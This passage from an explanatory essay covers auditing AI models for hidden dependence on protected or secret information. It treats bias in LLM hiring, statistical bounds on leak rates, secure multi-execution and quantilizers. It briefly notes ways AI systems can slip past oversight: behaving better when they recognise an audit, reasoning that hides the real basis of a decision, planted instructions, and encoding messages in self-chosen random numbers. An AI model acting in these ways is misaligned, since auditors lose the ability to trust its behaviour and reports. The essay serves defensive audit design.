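| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

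GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one to favor White names. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favored Black names, two favored them by margins that could be due to chance given how many models the team tested, and four showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' changes to training caused the reversal, but did not test this.

### Pairs that cancel out

Only the pairs that received different decisions contribute to the gap. Let b be the number in which only the White name got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black name did. If neither group had an advantage, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

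χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

When neither group has an advantage, χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, χ² is 509²/1,396 ≈ 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, it is 32²/1,775 ≈ 0.6, so there is no sign of a racial gap.

Yet GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4 percent). The differences cancel out in the average, so it favored neither race overall. But a rule that the name must not affect the decision applies to every applicant, and if the names caused those differences, GPT-5.4-mini broke that rule 1,775 times.

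Some of the differences may be noise. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model repeat its answers, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) warns that this does not guarantee identical outputs. An auditor can measure the noise by submitting the same CV twice under the same name. If the answer changes in 7 percent of those pairs too, the name probably has little effect. Swapping one White name for another would show whether the model responds to race or just to any change in a borderline application.

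### Audits that ask the wrong question

A model can also pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, and the gaps almost disappeared with short prompts. But when they added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates.

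The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so someone who read the reasoning for a single candidate would have had no reason to object.

The result can also depend on which decision the auditor measures. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more likely to offer women an interview. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by an average of 0.98 to 2.82 percent. An employer that audited only the interview decisions would have missed this salary gap.

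But those CVs differed in more than names and pronouns. The male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic", as real recommendations often do. Keita and colleagues took 300 of the CVs and varied the wording separately from the name and pronouns, testing four models in two recruiter roles each. The male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight cases. The male name and pronouns detectably raised it in four, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. An employer that removed only the names would have left much of the gap in place.

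### Eighty runs without a leak

Pandey and colleagues ran a paired audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant. They kept the free and busy slots the same, changed only the hidden reason for a busy slot, and alternated between the two versions. They registered the plan in advance and required the assistant to share times in a large fraction of the runs, because an assistant that refuses to answer leaks nothing and would pass the audit just by refusing.

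Their first analysis indicated a statistically significant leak, as did repeats with different random seeds. Then they read the assistant's messages and found that it had offered the same slots in both versions. Their software had been counting a word that appeared more often in one version because of a difference in phrasing. When they compared only the parts of the disclosure that mattered under their rule, such as the slots and any reason given, they found no leak in 80 runs.

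Eighty clean runs do not prove that the leak rate is zero. If the assistant leaks in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in 80 is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

The audit therefore gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the leak rate, with 95 percent confidence. An assistant that arranges 1,000 such meetings could still leak in 37 of them. The team would need about 3,000 runs without a leak to lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

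The bound applies only to runs like the ones in the test. A different calendar or request might cause a leak that repeating the same task would never reveal. An agent that recognizes an audit may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

### How many runs an audit needs

The calculation above counts each run as a leak or not. For an assistant that chooses partly at random, the auditor has to compare two rates instead. Suppose again that an interview raises the chance that the assistant chooses slot 11 from 50 to 60 percent.

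For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 50 and 60 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384. A slightly more careful version gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 runs with an interview and 390 without. Xu's figure of around 100 was only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

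The table uses the more careful version and assumes that interviews and ordinary meetings are equally common:

| Chance of slot 11 without and with an interview | Runs per condition | Leak per offer, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 58 | 0.049 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 0.0073 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 0.0018 |
| 50% and 51% | About 39,000 | 0.00007 |

Halving the difference makes the audit need about four times as many runs, but it also cuts the leak per offer to about a quarter. In every row, the leak per offer multiplied by the total number of runs is about 5.7 bits.

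A leak that is hard for an auditor to detect is usually also hard for a snooper to exploit. With rates of 50 and 60 percent, a colleague who knows the code and sees an offer of slot 11 can raise their estimate of the chance of an interview only from 50 to 54.5 percent. But if the secret stays the same for months, as an illness might, the evidence builds up. After about 160 offers that all depend on the same secret, the colleague could identify it correctly 90 percent of the time.

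A small average disclosure is not reassuring if it includes a few complete disclosures. An assistant might choose fairly in 999 situations out of 1,000 and reveal the secret in the other, perhaps because a planted instruction mentions a particular name. The auditor would need to test thousands of varied cases to have a good chance of finding the failure.

Auditors who measure many things must also allow for more false alarms. If they compare 20 unrelated features of an assistant's messages at the 5 percent level, they should expect about one to look like a leak by chance. Dividing the 5 percent by the number of comparisons prevents most of these errors, but each comparison then needs more runs to detect a real leak.

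### Making the visible choice without the secret

Designers can instead prevent the dependence by computing each visible action from authorized data alone. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) presents a general method for this, in which the computer runs a program once for each level of secrecy and lets each run produce only the outputs for its own level.

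The scheduling assistant would need two runs:

1. The public run receives the request and a calendar that marks slots only as free or busy. It alone can send messages to the user's colleagues.
2. The private run receives the full calendar. It alone can write to the user, for instance to suggest preparing for the interview. The system discards anything it tries to send to colleagues.

To prove that this works, let p be the program, x the full calendar and x↓L the version that the public run receives. Colleagues see only p(x↓L). If another calendar x′ has the same free and busy slots, then x↓L = x′↓L, so p(x↓L) = p(x′↓L), and colleagues see the same thing. If the assistant chooses at random, the probability of each output is the same for both calendars. The argument does not depend on how the assistant chooses, so it holds even if an attacker has planted a code.

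The method raises no false alarms either. A deterministic program that never leaked and that finishes produces the same outputs as before. This doesn't contradict the limits on monitors, because the method doesn't decide whether a program leaks. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that exact detection is impossible, and that methods of this kind therefore silently change any program that would have leaked.

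Devriese and Piessens tested the method on JavaScript, the language of most web pages, with two levels of secrecy. Running the two copies one after the other at least doubled the time for most of the test programs. Running them side by side on two processor cores added 2 to 25 percent to the time but used 50 to 100 percent more memory. One program, which spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs, got faster because the two copies could wait at the same time. A company that pays for a language model by the amount of text it processes would probably pay nearly twice as much for two full runs.

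The larger drawback is usually the lost information, such as the travel time to an interview across town. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* describes a later version that lets designers declare which secret information a program may release, so the user could choose to release travel times to the public run.

The runs may also produce conflicting outputs. If both choose at random, the public run might offer slot 10 while the private run's output tells the user to expect a meeting in slot 11. The system can avoid this by giving the public offer to the private run, which is allowed to receive it. It must never pass information from the private run to the public one, and it must not make the public run wait for the private one, because the delay could reveal the secret.

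### Secrets in the remaining data

Removing a detail from the input does not help if the rest of the input reveals it. Some employers delete names, sex and nationality from CVs before reading them. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tests this with 620 CVs and nine language models, keeping each candidate's listed languages the same in every version. The ordinary prose still revealed candidates' social and cultural background, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757. Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem with universities. Models favored candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

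An employer could delete the universities too, but they may be relevant to the job. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information inside the model instead. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, and the average list for Black candidates differs from the average for White candidates in a particular direction. Let v be the model's current list, u that direction (scaled to length 1) and b the midpoint between the two groups along it. They replaced v with

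v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies in the direction u. The new list always lies at the midpoint, whichever group the candidate seems to belong to. They did the same for sex, at every layer of the model.

This reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in all the tests, including those with universities. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Unlike a separate public run, the method gives no guarantee, since the model may represent race in other ways. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

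### Choosing at random among good actions

When an assistant needs private or risky information to do its job well, a designer can limit how strongly its choices depend on that information. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A program that always picks the highest-scoring action will pick a disastrous one if its score leaves out the disaster.

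A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of choosing, such as the habits of experienced staff. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random, weighted by P.

Suppose the phone company scores its assistant by the money it saves on disputed bills, and uses its human staff's habits as the base. With q = 20 percent, the quantilizer keeps the first two rows of this table and a third of the next:

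| Response to a disputed bill, by money saved | Staff | Always pick the best score | Quantilizer, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall until the deadline passes | 1% | 100% | 5% |
| Ask for more evidence | 9% | 0% | 45% |
| Offer a partial refund | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Refund in full | 60% | 0% | 0% |

If stalling costs a customer $100 and the other responses do no harm, the expected harm per case is $1 with the staff, $100 with an assistant that always picks the best-scoring response, and $5 with the quantilizer.

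The same limit holds for any harm. The formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives each action above the cut-off a probability of P(x)/q. Actions at the cut-off get less than that or the same, and those below it get zero. If Q(x) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action x, then Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every action. Let c(x) be the harm that action x does, which must not be negative. Then

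expected harm = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ [P(x)/q]c(x) = (1/q) × expected harm under P

With q = 20 percent, the quantilizer does at most five times as much harm as the staff. Nobody has to identify the harmful action in advance or even know that it exists. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

The bound gives little protection when the harm is common. The staff deny a full refund in 40 percent of cases, and the quantilizer denies it in all of them. Customers would notice the difference, but the quantilizer's rate is only 2.5 times the staff's, which is well within the limit.

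A quantilizer limits rare good choices as much as rare bad ones. If the staff would think of the best solution once in 1,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent can choose it at most 10 percent of the time. A smaller q would allow it more often, but would also weaken the protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limits of this kind would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

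The protection also weakens over a series of choices. Each step can multiply the probability of an action by 1/q, so k steps can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by (1/q)ᵏ. If the staff would take three particular steps in a row once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 10 percent could take them once in 1,000. A designer can avoid this by applying the method once to whole plans instead of to each step, but then needs a trusted distribution over those plans. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions should come from. Records of what staff did are an obvious source for disputed bills, but no such records exist for tasks that no human has performed.

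A quantilizer limits leaks by the same factor, as long as the base distribution does not depend on the secret. Whatever the secret is, the probability of each action is at most P(x)/q, so seeing the action can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most 1/q. That limit may be enough for a secret with many possible values, but the scheduling assistant's secret has only two, so the limit is too weak unless q is close to 1. Suppose the base gives slots 10 and 11 equal probability, and the assistant prefers slot 11 when the user has an interview and slot 10 otherwise. With q = 50 percent, it always picks its preferred slot and reveals the secret completely. With q = 90 percent, it picks the preferred slot only 55.6 percent of the time, so a colleague who sees the offer guesses correctly only that often, but the user gets almost no benefit from the preference. With q = 100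 percent, the offer leaks nothing and the preference has no effect.

All of this assumes the random choice is really random. An agent that supplies its own random numbers could choose them to encode a message, as a treaty sensor could with its signatures. The operator would need to supply the seed and check the result, much as Rinberg and colleagues did for a language model's words.
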